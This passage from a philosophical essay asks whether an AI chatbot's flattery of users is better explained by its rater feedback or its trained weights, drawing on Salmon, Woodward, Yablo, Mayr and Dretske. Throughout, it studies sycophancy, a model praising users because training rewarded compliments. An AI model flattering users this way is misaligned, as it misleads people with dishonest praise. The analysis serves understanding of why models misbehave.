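| Flattering type of weights | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The five conditions don't determine the value of α. Kinney suggests experiments on how people weigh distance against probability. Until there is good evidence about α, we can't use the measure to settle whether the feedback or the weights better explain the flattery.

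The value at which the feedback overtakes the weights also depends on how many steps we include in the graph. If we add the final scores as a step between the weights and the reply, the longest path has three arrows, and π for the weights falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The feedback then overtakes the weights only above α = 0.83. Adding this step doesn't change the feedback, the weights or their effect on the reply.

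### Does adding history always help?

The last row of the table matters most for the dispute because it doesn't depend on α. Citing the feedback along with the weights gives a higher score than citing the weights alone, although the feedback adds nothing to the prediction. Kinney proves more generally, in his Proposition 3.4, that explanatory power increases at each step as we add to an effect's direct causes their own causes, then the causes of those, and so on.

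The direct causes screen off everything earlier, so adding earlier causes leaves the probability x unchanged. Each addition makes the farthest cited cause more distant, so π falls. The ratio's numerator stays the same while its denominator shrinks, so the result grows.

The whole gain comes from π, and π matters only because condition 4 makes distance count in favour of an explanation. Anyone who sides with Brandon can reverse condition 4, so that nearer causes explain better, and run the same proof with distance in place of proximity. The flattering weights alone then have a power of 0.315 / (1.285 + 0.5α), and the weights together with the feedback have only 0.315 / (1.285 + α), so adding history always makes this explanation worse. The proposition shows that one can consistently value both history and prediction and combine them in a precise measure, but it gives no reason to value history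 to someone who doesn't already.

The proposition should also be restricted to cases where the cited causes make the effect more probable, because it fails otherwise. Consider a model with weights of the other type that flatters a user anyway. Its weights give x = 0.1, well below 0.485, so the numerator is negative. At α = 1 the weights alone have a power of −0.35, and adding the feedback lowers it to −0.66. Condition 4 requires this, but it fits poorly with the view that the measure is meant to express. Railton describes a milkweed plant that survives a dose of herbicide, although the dose cut its chance of lasting a day from 0.9999 to 0.05. He counts the spraying as part of the explanation of its survival, because that is how the plant came to have the chance it had. The measure gives the spraying negative power, and would give it an even lower power if it lay further back.

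Kinney's measure also leaves out any value in the middle of a causal history, because a complete history scores the same as one that reaches equally far back but is missing some of the steps. He offers the proposition as his answer to readers who might object that the measure tracks only how far back an explanation reaches and not how much of the story it fills in. But each of his larger sets of causes contains all the nearer ones, so he never compares a complete history with an incomplete one. In a training run with a million steps, where the weights after each step are a separate link in the chain, an explanation that cites only the final weights and the very first cause has π = 0 and the same x as an explanation that cites every step between them.

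The philosopher Marc Lange argues in *Against Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Quality* that no overall numerical measure of this sort can agree with our judgements and with scientific practice in every case. Kinney accepts this but claims that in some cases history and prediction are the only main things that determine how good an explanation is. In those cases, he says, the formula makes a vague idea precise. Such cases might be rare, because an explanation can disappoint in ways that the formula's three quantities don't cover. Lewis lists several: the explainer may have had no good reason to believe the explanation, the listener may have known it already, or it may concern a part of the history that she didn't ask about.

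### The blue chalk

Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, raises a more basic difficulty for explaining events by describing their causal history. In his example, a pool player chalks her cue stick with blue chalk and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. On Salmon's theory, we explain this by describing the stick meeting the cue ball, the cue ball rolling, the collision, and the eight ball rolling. But the stick gave the cue ball both momentum and a blue spot, and the ball carried both across the table. Both are marks in Salmon's sense. Only the momentum helps explain why the eight ball went into the pocket, and we can't tell that from the network of processes and interactions.

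The old counterexamples raise the same problem. If the witch touches the salt with her wand while casting the spell, the hex is part of a real causal interaction with the salt. In 1994 Salmon replaced marks with quantities that physics conserves, such as momentum, but the problem remains because the cue ball also carries angular momentum and electric charge, and neither matters to the shot. Hitchcock argues that the problem arises because relevance holds between properties, while the network picks out only objects and their paths through space and time.

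Kinney's measure handles the chalk correctly. Colouring the cue ball leaves the probability of the shot unchanged, so by condition 3 the colour has no explanatory power. But the measure has a problem with causes that matter only a little. Once an explanation cites the weights, the power that an earlier cause adds depends on its distance in the graph and not on how much difference it made. Suppose the raters' office was warm and the warmth made them very slightly more generous, which puts the warmth one step before the feedback. At α = 1, adding the warmth to an explanation that already cites the feedback and the weights raises its power from 0.19 to 0.25. Adding the company's decision to hire raters who love compliments, if placed at the same step, would raise the power by exactly as much.

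### A run with a million steps

The problem is worse for a neural network, because every training step is a causal interaction that changes the weights. An essay on beekeeping changes them, and so does a rater's approval of a compliment. A complete record of a million steps would be a true and detailed causal history of the network's flattery, but a reader could go through all of it without learning that the compliments mattered and the beekeeping didn't.

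Woodward makes a similar point about gases. Tracing every molecule is hopeless, so physicists make general assumptions about the molecules' speeds and the forces between them, and derive the behaviour of the whole gas. Saying only that the gas's behaviour somehow results from colliding molecules is trivial. "Gradient descent on the training data produced a flattering model" is trivial in the same way. It is true information about the model's causal history, but the same explanation would apply equally well to a model that insulted its users.

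Neither Lewis nor Railton requires an explanation to list steps, however. Lewis allows an explanation to describe a pattern of events, and sometimes to treat the pattern as one large scattered event. "The raters rewarded compliments" describes such a pattern, spread over many training steps. Railton similarly allows for statistics. We learn something about why mill workers fall ill from the correlation between cotton fibre in the air and brown lung disease, even if nobody has traced the fibres through one worker's lungs.

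This makes the history manageable, but a long run contains countless patterns. For example, the raters rewarded compliments, and perhaps most of the essays on beekeeping came before those on chess. To tell which pattern explains the flattery, we have to ask whether the model would have flattered less if that pattern had been different. Hitchcock thinks that any successful account of explanatory relevance must look roughly like this, and he points to Woodward's earlier proposal that an explanation should help us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It also matters whether we ask about a single step or the whole run. Removing any one of a million steps may make no noticeable difference to the flattery, while replacing flawed feedback with clean feedback throughout cuts its rate to a third.

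Someone who defends historical explanation therefore needs a test of relevance, which might bring back the screening-off rule. Salmon's 1984 theory still begins with statistical relevance, and Hitchcock considers whether that could separate relevant causes from irrelevant ones. He suggests that physical connections and probabilities might together make up explanatory relevance, though he offers this only as a programme. But the feedback becomes irrelevant only if we hold the weights fixed while we vary it. If we let the weights change with it, the feedback is relevant and the order of the beekeeping essays probably isn't.

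Letting the weights change suits the historical view better, because the question is then what the flattery depended on rather than what someone who knows the weights could still learn. But it also narrows the view, since an event in the training run no longer explains the flattery merely because it affected the weights.

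## The view that the best cause to cite is the one that matches the effect

To find which part of a training run mattered, we ask whether the model would have flattered less if that part had been different. Many descriptions of a cause pass this test. The model would have flattered less with clean feedback or with certain other weights, and we can describe those weights by a single feature or by a list of billions of numbers. Some philosophers choose among such descriptions by *proportionality*, the principle that a cited cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires.

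### A pigeon that pecks at red

The philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrated the demand with a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. We can say it pecked because the target was scarlet or because the target was red. Yablo prefers "red", since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too.

Scarlet is a more specific version of red, and red is a more specific version of coloured. On Yablo's definition, a cause is proportional to its effect when two conditions hold:

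1. If any less specific version of the cause had been present without the cause itself, the effect would not have happened.
2. If the cause had been present without any one of its more specific versions, the effect would still have happened.

Red meets both conditions. The pigeon would have ignored a coloured target that wasn't red, and it would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet. Scarlet fails condition 1, because the pigeon would also have pecked at another shade of red. "Coloured" fails condition 2, because the pigeon ignores blue.

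"It pecked because the target was scarlet" can still be true. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, uses a minimal test for causation, on which X causes Y in given circumstances if at least one intervention that changes X would also change Y. Changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking, so the claim passes the test. But it omits the fact that other reds would also have worked. Claims can omit more or less, so Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree and separates it from truth.

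His earlier formulation required, roughly, that each value of the cause go with a different value of the effect. Two objections persuaded him to replace it. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) describes a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so the variable matches the pecking perfectly, although it doesn't cover crimson, green or any other colour.

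Shapiro and Sober (2012), in *Against proportionality*, argue against the idea that a causal claim must say no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. In their example, X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. Neither value is necessary for Y = 6, yet it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 when X was 3. Similarly, a model's rate of flattery could rise with the reward for compliments up to a point and then fall, so that a weak reward and a very strong one produce the same rate. If a model was trained with the weak reward, that reward still caused its flattery.

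Woodward's revised principle, P\*, applies to causal claims that pass the minimal test and concern the same effect. Other things being equal, we should prefer the claim that more fully shows what the effect depends on. "Red or not red" is preferable to "scarlet or cyan" because it covers every colour. Shapiro and Sober's function also passes, since it gives the value of Y for every value of X. Their objection still succeeds against anyone who makes proportionality a condition of truth, but P\* no longer includes that condition.

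Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, is not entirely convinced that the example should make us give up the old one-to-one requirement. But he points out that even under P\*, no explanation in terms of scarlet is better than the one in terms of red.

### When we may leave a cause out

Suppose that an experimenter fixes the target as red and varies its shade. The shade matters to the pigeon in general, since some shades are green, but within red it makes no difference. Woodward calls this *conditional irrelevance*. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X when three things are true:

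1. Some intervention on X would change E.
2. Some intervention on Y would change E.
3. If somebody holds X fixed by intervention, no further intervention on Y that is compatible with that value of X would change E.

The chain H → W → B fits this definition. Changing the feedback changes the rate of flattery, and so does changing the weights. But if somebody installs a particular file of weights, changing the feedback in the earlier training run makes no difference to the replies. The barometer fails condition 2, so Woodward's version of screening off distinguishes a remote cause from a symptom, as the repaired form of Salmon's model does.

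His version also treats the training history and the weights differently. In terms of probability, a complete training history screens off the weights, just as the weights screen off the history. But an engineer can leave the history as it was and overwrite the weights file afterwards, and the model will then behave differently. So holding the weights fixed makes the history irrelevant, but not the reverse. A defender of Salmon's screening-off rule might use this to explain why the screening runs only one way, but would still have no reason to stop at the weights, because holding the final scores fixed makes the weights irrelevant in exactly the same way.

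Woodward also draws a weaker conclusion from irrelevance than Salmon did. On his account, whether a factor is irrelevant depends on what is being explained. Once we know the temperature and volume of a given quantity of gas, the positions of its molecules almost never matter to the pressure, but they matter a great deal to where a particular molecule will be a moment later. Similarly, the feedback is irrelevant to the next reply once the weights are fixed, but it is relevant to why the training ended in those weights, since we can't hold the weights fixed while asking what they depended on.

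Also, if a factor is irrelevant, we may leave it out, but we may still cite it. Woodward imagines a colour variable that distinguishes every shade, together with a rule listing which shades make the pigeon peck. He grants that this explains the pecking as well as "red" does, although it is less economical. Similarly, someone who cites the weights may leave out the feedback, but citing both is no mistake, and it also tells us what would have happened if the feedback had been clean.

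Laypeople also seem willing to count both a general property and the specific states that realise it as causes. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo found this in three experiments that tested whether people think the two compete to be the cause.

Woodward also requires that an explanation be *exhibited*, meaning that it must show how the effect depends on the cause. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred. He had helped to create the theory that describes how electrons behave, and perhaps one could in principle derive superconductivity from it. But nobody had explained superconductivity until Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer showed what it depends on. Woodward compares this to the difference between claiming that a proof exists and writing it down.

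A model's behaviour follows from its weights, but under Woodward's requirement, saying that the weights therefore explain everything the model does is mostly a claim that an explanation exists. The case differs somewhat from Feynman's, because anyone with the file of weights can run the model and obtain its reply step by step, and Woodward allows that a derivation may count as exhibited even if no human can follow it. Running the model shows that these weights produce this compliment, but not which other weights would also have produced it or what we would have had to change to prevent it.

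### Two recipes and two hundred models

An invented example shows how these ideas rank the causes of flattery. A laboratory trains 200 models, half with recipe R, which rewards compliments, and half with recipe S, which doesn't. Each run has its own random seed, and no two runs end in the same weights. Of the 100 models from recipe R, 95 are flattering, and of the 100 from recipe S, 5 are. We want to know why model 17, which came from recipe R, is flattering.

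One answer is the complete list of its weights. Another is recipe R. Suppose also that all 100 flattering models share some property F of their weights, and that no other model has it. F might be a piece of computation that detects when users are showing their own work and then gives words of praise higher scores. A researcher must be able to find F without first checking whether the model flatters. Otherwise F would be like the "dormitive virtue" that Molière's doctor cites to explain why opium puts people to sleep.

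For comparison, the table also includes the complete record of run 17, with every training example and the seed.

| Cause cited | Place in the chain | Models that share it | Flattering models among those with it | Flattering models among those without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record of run 17 | Early | 1 | 1 of 1 | 99 of 199 |
| Recipe R | Early | 100 | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Exact weights of model 17 | Late | 1 | 1 of 1 | 99 of 199 |
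| Property F | Late | 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Citing Model 17's exact weights is like citing scarlet. The model would still have flattered with any of the 99 other flattering lists of weights, so its own list includes much detail that made no difference. F is like red because it applies to every model that flatters and to no others.

F also screens off the recipe, meaning that once we know whether a model has F, learning its recipe doesn't help us predict whether it flatters. All 100 models with F flatter, whether they came from recipe R (95 models) or recipe S (5), and none of the 100 models without F flatters, whether they came from R (5) or S (95). If we suppose that engineers could install or remove F, the recipe is also irrelevant in Woodward's sense, because a model from recipe S with F installed would flatter and a model from recipe R without F would not.

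Proportionality concerns how specific a cause is, and a cause of any specificity can lie early or late in the chain. It therefore doesn't favour late causes. The exact weights are as late as F but fit much worse because they are too specific, and the complete record of run 17 is too specific although it is as early as the recipe. Proportionality also doesn't favour the recipe merely because it is general.

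The recipe comes second to F because it gets ten models wrong, the five from recipe R that don't flatter and the five from recipe S that do. It is less clear how to measure such a near miss. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a comment on Woodward's account, says that he has far less to say about causes that only change probabilities than about deterministic ones. When the cause and the effect have two values each, it reads him as advising us to choose the cause on which interventions are most informative about the effect. A simple measure of this is the rate of the effect with the cause minus the rate without it, which is 1 for F, 0.90 for the recipe and about 0.50 for the exact weights of model 17.

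The comment also mentions a measure by Pocheville and colleagues that uses *mutual information*, which is how much learning one thing tells us about another, in bits. By this measure, the recipe provides about 0.71 bits about whether a model flatters, and F provides the full 1 bit. A variable that distinguishes all 200 lists of weights also provides 1 bit, but specifying a list takes about 7.6 bits. This agrees with Woodward's remark that the full catalogue of shades captures as much about the pecking as "red" does, but less economically. A catalogue of only these 200 lists also wouldn't help if the laboratory trained model 201, whereas someone who knew F could check the new model for it.

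All this assumes that somebody can say what F is. P\* compares only explanations that we can actually produce, so it excludes a property that nobody can state. Without F, the remaining candidates are the exact weights, the record of the run and the recipe. The weights and the record give us information about only one model. From the recipe, we learn that switching from R to S would cut the share of flattering models from 95 per cent to 5 per cent. The recipe is therefore the best explanation available when nobody can state F.

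F might be missing because researchers haven't found it yet, or because the 100 models flatter by 100 different means and there is nothing to find. Woodward discusses the second possibility for physics, quoting Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who call it "model chaos". If small-scale details always mattered, they write, we would have to model the quarks in a bulldozer to predict what the bulldozer does. Physics is possible because such details don't matter for many purposes. Whether the same is true of neural networks is an empirical question, and so is how much models from one recipe differ from seed to seed.

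Under Woodward's criteria, the best explanation of model 17 changes on the day somebody discovers F, although nothing about the model has changed. This may seem odd, but it would not trouble Woodward, because he intends his criteria to guide researchers who are choosing among available explanations. He adds that whether anyone has exhibited an explanation is an objective fact, even though human limits affect which ones people manage to exhibit. This will not satisfy someone who wants to know what *really* explains the flattery, regardless of what anyone can state. That person would say that F, if it exists, was the better explanation all along and the recipe was only a substitute for it.

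In practice researchers may find only something that falls short of F. Suppose that 90 of the 95 flattering models from recipe R have a property G, as does 1 of the 5 flattering models from recipe S, and that no other model has it. All 91 models with G flatter, whatever their recipe. Among the models without G, 5 of the 10 from recipe R flatter, but only 4 of the 99 from recipe S, so using R rather than S still raises the probability of flattery from about 4 per cent to 50 per cent. Woodward thinks that this situation is common in psychology, because facts about the brain probably still matter to many psychological phenomena once the psychological facts are taken into account. An explanation that combines both kinds of fact is then better than one that cites either alone. By the same reasoning, an explanation of flattery should cite both G and the recipe, even though the exact weights screen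 off the recipe completely.

### Every possible cause at once

If an explanation is better when it covers more of what an effect depends on, it is not obvious how much it should cover. Franklin-Hall supposes that the pigeon would also peck if somebody fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity. We could then say that it pecked because the target was red, or somebody fed it, tickled it or stimulated its brain. This cause covers every way of getting the pigeon to peck, so it seems more proportional than "red". But it leaves us not knowing which of these happened. Franklin-Hall says that such explanations are too abstract and induce "explanatory hypoxia".

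She gives a more realistic example from ecology. Foxes multiplied last season, and now there are few rabbits. The natural explanation is that the foxes ate them. If we had to cite every possible way of losing rabbits, we would have to say that there were more foxes, a flood, hunters, rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. Likewise, we would have to explain model 17's flattery by saying that its weights had F, its system prompt told it to flatter, or a filter on its output added compliments.

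Franklin-Hall argues that stability does not give Woodward a reason to prefer "red" to the combined cause. A causal relationship is *stable* to the extent that it continues to hold when background conditions change. The combined cause seems less stable because it needs more background conditions than "red" does, since each way of making the pigeon peck has its own. Red works only in the light, for example, while tickling works in the dark too. But she answers that one can build each condition into the cause, as in "a red target in good light, or tickling with the nerves of the chin intact", and so on. The resulting cause covers every way of making the pigeon peck and depends on no further conditions. She concludes that Woodward needs a restriction on which variables may appear in explanations, and that so far he has none.

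Woodward replies that the combined cause merges variables that can change independently. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon or not, whatever the colour of the target. Blindfolding the pigeon breaks the connection between colour and pecking but leaves the effect of tickling unchanged. Only separate variables can represent this, so they show more of what the pecking depends on and are better by the standard of P\*. This answers what makes the pigeon peck in general. But on a particular occasion when only the red target made it peck, Woodward says the connection with tickling is arguably irrelevant.

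Blanchard deals with the single occasion more directly. On his reading of Woodward's theory, the point of explaining an event is to identify interventions that would have changed it. We learn everything from "red" that we learn from "scarlet rather than cyan", since changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red, and we also learn about the other colours. But we can't learn from the combined cause that changing the colour *and nothing else* would have prevented the pecking, because it leaves open whether somebody was also tickling the pigeon.

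Blanchard therefore says that covering more circumstances improves an explanation when the additional ones are *alternatives* to those it already covers. Scarlet and crimson are alternatives because a target can't be both all over at once, whereas a pigeon can see red while somebody tickles it. He adds a principle of *specificity*, which counts against an explanation that presents something as a possible point of intervention when changing it would have made no difference. For example, Suzy broke a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second, and any speed above 3 would have been enough. A good explanation is that she threw it at more than 3 metres per second. Her exact speed is unnecessary detail, but "either she threw a rock at more than 3 metres per second or a bomb exploded nearby" is not specific enough, because preventing a bomb that never existed would not have saved the window.

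One could object that a vague explanation doesn't imply that the bomb mattered, but only leaves the possibility open. Blanchard's principle depends on counting this as a defect in the explanation itself, not just in how someone phrased it. That seems reasonable if explanations are meant to help people find what they could have changed. The combined cause is not always a bad explanation, though. Blanchard thinks it is a perfectly good answer to "Why do pigeons peck?", and a similar list could answer "Why do chatbots flatter?"

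His two principles settle most comparisons among the candidates for model 17. A model has only one list of weights at a time, so other lists are alternatives to its own, and F is better than the exact list. A gushing system prompt is not an alternative to F, since a model could have both, and specificity favours F alone if the prompt played no part. But the principles don't rank F against the recipe. Neither is a more specific version of the other, and an explanation that cites F doesn't show what would have happened under recipe S. In a footnote, Franklin-Hall similarly distinguishes explanations that differ in level from explanations that cite an earlier or a later cause in one chain. Yablo's original question about scarlet and red was about level, which may be why it gives no direct answer about remote causes.

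### Causes that work in other cases

Stability does bear on remote causes. In one of Lewis's examples, he writes a strong letter of recommendation for a candidate, who gets the job. The runner-up takes a job elsewhere and displaces another candidate, who ends up at a different university, meets his spouse there, and has a child who later dies. Lewis counts his letter as a cause of the death, but a *sensitive* one, because almost any change in the circumstances would have broken the chain. Woodward calls such causes unstable.

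*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) argues that a remote cause is weaker the more abnormal the circumstances must be for the chain to run from start to finish, rather than the more links the chain has. A long chain that works almost every time could then explain the effect better than a short one that needs a coincidence. This differs from Kinney's approach, which counts arrows.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives a reason to care about stability. It describes a game in which a speaker explains a fact to a listener without knowing exactly why the listener asked. The listener then chooses one variable to change, and does better if changing it would change the fact under more background conditions. The speaker should therefore cite a cause that affects the fact under many conditions.

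We can play this game with the two recipes by treating the seed as a background condition. Suppose the laboratory used the same 100 seeds for both. Recipe R produces flattery with 95 of them and recipe S with 5, so switching from R to S would have removed the flattery for between 90 and 95 seeds, depending on how far the two sets overlap. Recipe R is therefore a stable cause of flattery, although it is further from the reply than the weights are. Five runs with recipe S also ended in flattering models, but only because of their seeds.

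F is even more stable within these 200 models, because it goes with flattery under either recipe and with any seed. However, a description of F in terms of particular weights would not apply to a network of a different design. An instruction to reward compliments would still make sense there, and might have the same effect. The recipe could therefore be the more stable cause if the thing to be explained is instead flattery in chatbots of many designs.

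Nagel and Stephan (2016), in *Explanations in Causal Chains*, tested whether people treat remote causes this way. In their first experiment, 106 participants learned about an unknown kind of deep-sea fish from an animated display. By intervening on one fish repeatedly, they found that A always produced B and that B always produced C. They then rated how appropriate it was to say that A was crucial for C in this fish, and did the same for B. They gave A and B equal ratings.

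Next, the participants saw the same fish again, along with nine others of its kind. For one group of participants, all ten fish behaved alike. For the other group, A produced B and C only in the original fish and had no effect on either in the other nine. Both groups then rated A and B for the original fish again. The participants who had seen the chain fail in the other fish now rated A lower as an explanation, but not B, even though C still followed A every time in the original fish. Their estimates of how strongly the events went together, in that fish or in the kind as a whole, did not account for the drop. A second experiment, with 216 participants and better-controlled materials about artefacts, produced the same result.

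The equal ratings at the start suggest that the extra link alone didn't lower the remote cause's rating. People rated it lower once they learned that the mechanism failed in other cases. The failure always occurred between A and B, so participants had no example of B without C, which may be why B kept its rating. The experiments concern what people accept as an explanation, and people could be wrong about that. They also compare a chain that worked in ten fish out of ten with one that worked in one out of ten, so they don't show how people would judge a recipe that works for 95 seeds out of 100. Still, the extreme cases suggest that someone who learned that 95 of the 100 models from recipe S don't flatter would probably stop calling the recipe crucial to the flattery of the other five, even though repeating any of those five runs with the same seed would produce a flattering model again.

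## The view that history answers a different question

Someone who asks why a model flattered a user may want to know why the network, taken as given, produced that reply, or why the network is like this in the first place. The comparisons so far have treated the weights and the feedback as rival answers to one question. But if the weights explain the reply and the training history explains the network, we don't have to rank them.

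### How birds migrate, and why

The biologist Ernst Mayr made a distinction of this kind in 1961. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) explain in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* that a *proximate cause* is an immediate, mechanical influence on a trait, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in a bird's brain. An *ultimate cause* is historical, and explains why an organism has one trait rather than another, often through natural selection. In Mayr's example of bird migration, a physiologist can find out how a bird times its journey and finds its way, while an evolutionary biologist can find out what its ancestors gained by migrating. Mayr thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments about "the cause" of something if they had noticed that one side meant the proximate cause and the other the ultimate one.

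Laland and colleagues draw Mayr's view as a causal graph. In this graph, once we know a bird's genes and environment, learning about earlier generations gives us no more information about its traits. So Mayr's view, at least as they draw it, already implies that the present state screens off the past. The past still matters because biologists also want to know where the present genes came from.

The distinction helps to identify answers to the wrong question. Rama (2024), in *Explanatory Domains and Reciprocal Causation*, discusses the *phylogeny fallacy*, the mistake of citing evolution to explain how an individual develops. For example, calling a trait innate doesn't describe how it develops. "It picked that up in training" is an equally poor answer to the question of how a chatbot recognises that a poem is the user's own work. The *ontogeny fallacy* is the mistake of giving a developmental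 explanation in place of an evolutionary one. A developer would make a similar mistake by pointing to a diagram of the computation when asked which rewards led to it.

Laland and colleagues object that migration is an unusually convenient example. Birds respond to the seasons but don't change them, so biologists can study the physiology and the selection separately. This is harder to do with the peacock's tail. Peacocks have long tails because peahens preferred them, and that preference evolved along with the tails. To explain the tail historically, we therefore have to describe how peahens choose mates, which is a proximate matter. Similarly, earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil affects which worms do well.

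A network that learns from grades on its own output resembles the peacock more than the migrating bird. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used came from people reacting to replies ChatGPT had already given. Explaining why later weights make compliments more likely may therefore require describing how the model behaved with earlier weights. But the final weights still screen off the history, because each round of training affects the final reply only through the weights that come after it.

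Laland and colleagues add that the way organisms develop makes some variants more likely to arise than others. Separate populations of African cichlid fish have evolved very similar traits. This is a well-known example of the power of selection, but the similarity may partly come from a developmental system the fish share. Similarly, a network may have a feature partly because its design makes that feature easy for gradient descent to reach, and not only because raters rewarded it.

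Rama agrees that development matters to evolution, but thinks that many of Mayr's critics mix two kinds of explanation when they describe development and evolution as interacting causes. He prefers the view that causes act only on individuals. This dispute hardly arises for a single network, because every step of its training acts on that network and there is no population.

### Triggers and wiring

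Salmon's 1984 theory contains a similar division between *etiological* explanation, which covers an event's past, and *constitutive* explanation, which covers the mechanism inside the event. The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a distinction in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that fits a network more closely. When a room cools and the thermostat switches on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the *triggering cause*. Dretske would call the electrician's connecting the thermostat to the furnace a *structuring cause*, because it explains why a drop in temperature switches on the furnace rather than opening the garage door. For a chatbot, the user's message triggers the reply, and the training is a structuring cause because it arranged the weights so that such a message leads to a compliment.

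But someone could also answer the question about the furnace by pointing to the wire. Given the wire, who installed it and why makes no difference to what the furnace does, so the wire screens off the electrician just as the weights screen off the feedback. The only thing the electrician explains that the wire doesn't is how the wire got there, and hardly anybody denies that he explains that. Even those who think that each link in a causal chain explains only the next one agree that flawed feedback explains the weights.

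Mayr's proposal can therefore end a dispute between people who are asking different questions. It doesn't settle whether the feedback also belongs in an explanation of the reply itself.

One could also divide the reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes a *dual explanandum strategy*, on which two causes are relevant to different properties of the same effect. Suppose a belief leads you to hail a cab. Some physical property of your brain explains exactly how your arm moves, and the content of the belief explains why you are hailing a cab. Similarly, the exact weights might explain why the model called a poem "luminous", and the feedback might explain why it complimented the poem at all.

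But whatever produces the exact movement also produces the hailing, so the hailing has two causes after all. Likewise, the exact weights determine both that the reply is a compliment and which compliment it is. Defenders of the strategy can say that two causes of the same thing are harmless when they aren't independent. This defence works well for the feedback and the weights, since the feedback produced the weights, but it gives up the idea that they explain different things.

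### What a circuit is for

Some questions that seem to be about the present, such as "What is the heart for?", may be about history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. On the account that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973, this is because pumping explains why we have hearts and thumping does not. Philosophers call such accounts of function *etiological*. Buller's *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* summarises the one that Ruth Millikan developed for biology, in which producing an effect is a function of an item if items of that type spread because they produced that effect in the past.

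Etiological accounts of function imply that two physically identical things can have different functions. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, which philosophers call Swampman, goes home and talks as Davidson would have. Davidson argued that the replica would have no thoughts, because it had never learned what its words refer to. On an etiological account, its heart would also have no function, although it would pump exactly as Davidson's did.

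For a neural network, the counterpart is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of a trained chatbot. This is possible, though the chance is negligible. A network using those numbers would give the same replies as the chatbot, including the same mistakes.

Researchers who study the inside of networks look for *circuits*, parts of the computation that together do an identifiable job. Suppose they find a circuit that becomes active on sarcastic messages, and the model takes sarcasm literally when they switch it off. They conclude that the circuit is for detecting sarcasm. That may be enough on Robert Cummins's 1975 account, which defines a part's function as its contribution to something the whole system can do. The same circuit in the random file would then have the same function. But if the researchers mean "for" in Wright's sense, they are also claiming that the circuit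 is there because it detected sarcasm during training. Experiments on the finished weights don't test that claim directly.

Philosophers have applied both approaches to language models. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding proposes that a component represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the component can misrepresent the property. Researchers can look for all three conditions in a finished network. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière appeal to history instead. They argue that an internal state can be about the world if training selected it for carrying information about the world, and that fine-tuning on people's preferences can select states in this way.

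The choice matters if the circuit also becomes active on sincere but gushing restaurant reviews. We could say that it detects sarcasm and is wrong about the reviews, or that it detects exaggeration and is right about them. Both descriptions fit everything the network does. If the circuit formed because it helped the model predict how people answer sarcastic remarks, and the training data contained hardly any gushing reviews, an etiological account favours "sarcasm". Here the history can give us information that the weights don't, because we are asking what counts as a mistake, not what the network will do.

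Even a complete history might not settle what the circuit is for. Millikan gives the example of a mechanism that moves pigment in a chameleon's skin. This matches the animal to its background, so it is hard to see and is protected from predators. Millikan counts all of these effects as functions of the mechanism, because it spread by protecting chameleons. Buller objects that functions don't pass along such a chain. A car's alternator charges the battery and the battery turns over the starter motor, but turning over the starter motor is not a function of the alternator. He concludes that the chameleon's mechanism functions only to produce its immediate effect. By the same reasoning, the circuit would be for producing a certain pattern of numbers when certain words come in, and detecting sarcasm would be something the rest of the network does with that pattern.

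Philosophers also disagree about whether selection explains why an individual has its traits. Buller argues that it only changes how common a trait is. By his reasoning, if the laboratory with 200 models deletes every model that doesn't flatter, the deletion explains why all the remaining models flatter, but not why model 17 does, since model 17 would have flattered anyway.

Karen Neander argued that selection does more than this when mutations accumulate. Suppose a trait needs two mutations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring at birth. If selection has already spread one of them through the population, a newborn needs only the other. If it hasn't, the newborn usually needs both at once, a one-in-a-million chance. Neander therefore counts selection among the causes of the trait. Buller answers that selection made the trait more likely to appear somewhere in the population,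 but not in any particular newborn, whose traits we can explain by citing its parent's genes and its own mutation.

This dispute doesn't arise for gradient descent, because it changes the same network whose behaviour we want to explain. If training strengthened the circuit in model 17, that is why model 17 has a strong circuit. Dretske relied on individual learning rather than evolution for much the same reason.

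### Does a function do any work?

The random file has no sarcasm detector in Wright's sense, yet it replies to sarcasm exactly as the trained model does. What the circuit is *for* therefore seems to have no effect on the reply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* illustrates this sort of irrelevance with a slippery yellow banana peel that makes somebody fall. The peel would have caused the fall in any colour, and the circuit's function seems to be irrelevant to the reply in the same way.

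Philosophers of mind face the same problem with beliefs. Many of them think that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings and past, so two people with identical brains could have beliefs about different things but would still move in the same way. Buller gives a general form of the argument that he thinks motivates explaining behaviour by internal states alone. An outside condition can affect a person's behaviour only by affecting their internal states, and those states already carry its effect, so citing the condition adds nothing to the explanation. Applied to neural networks, with training as the outside condition, this is the view that training history explains nothing about a network's behaviour beyond what its weights already explain.

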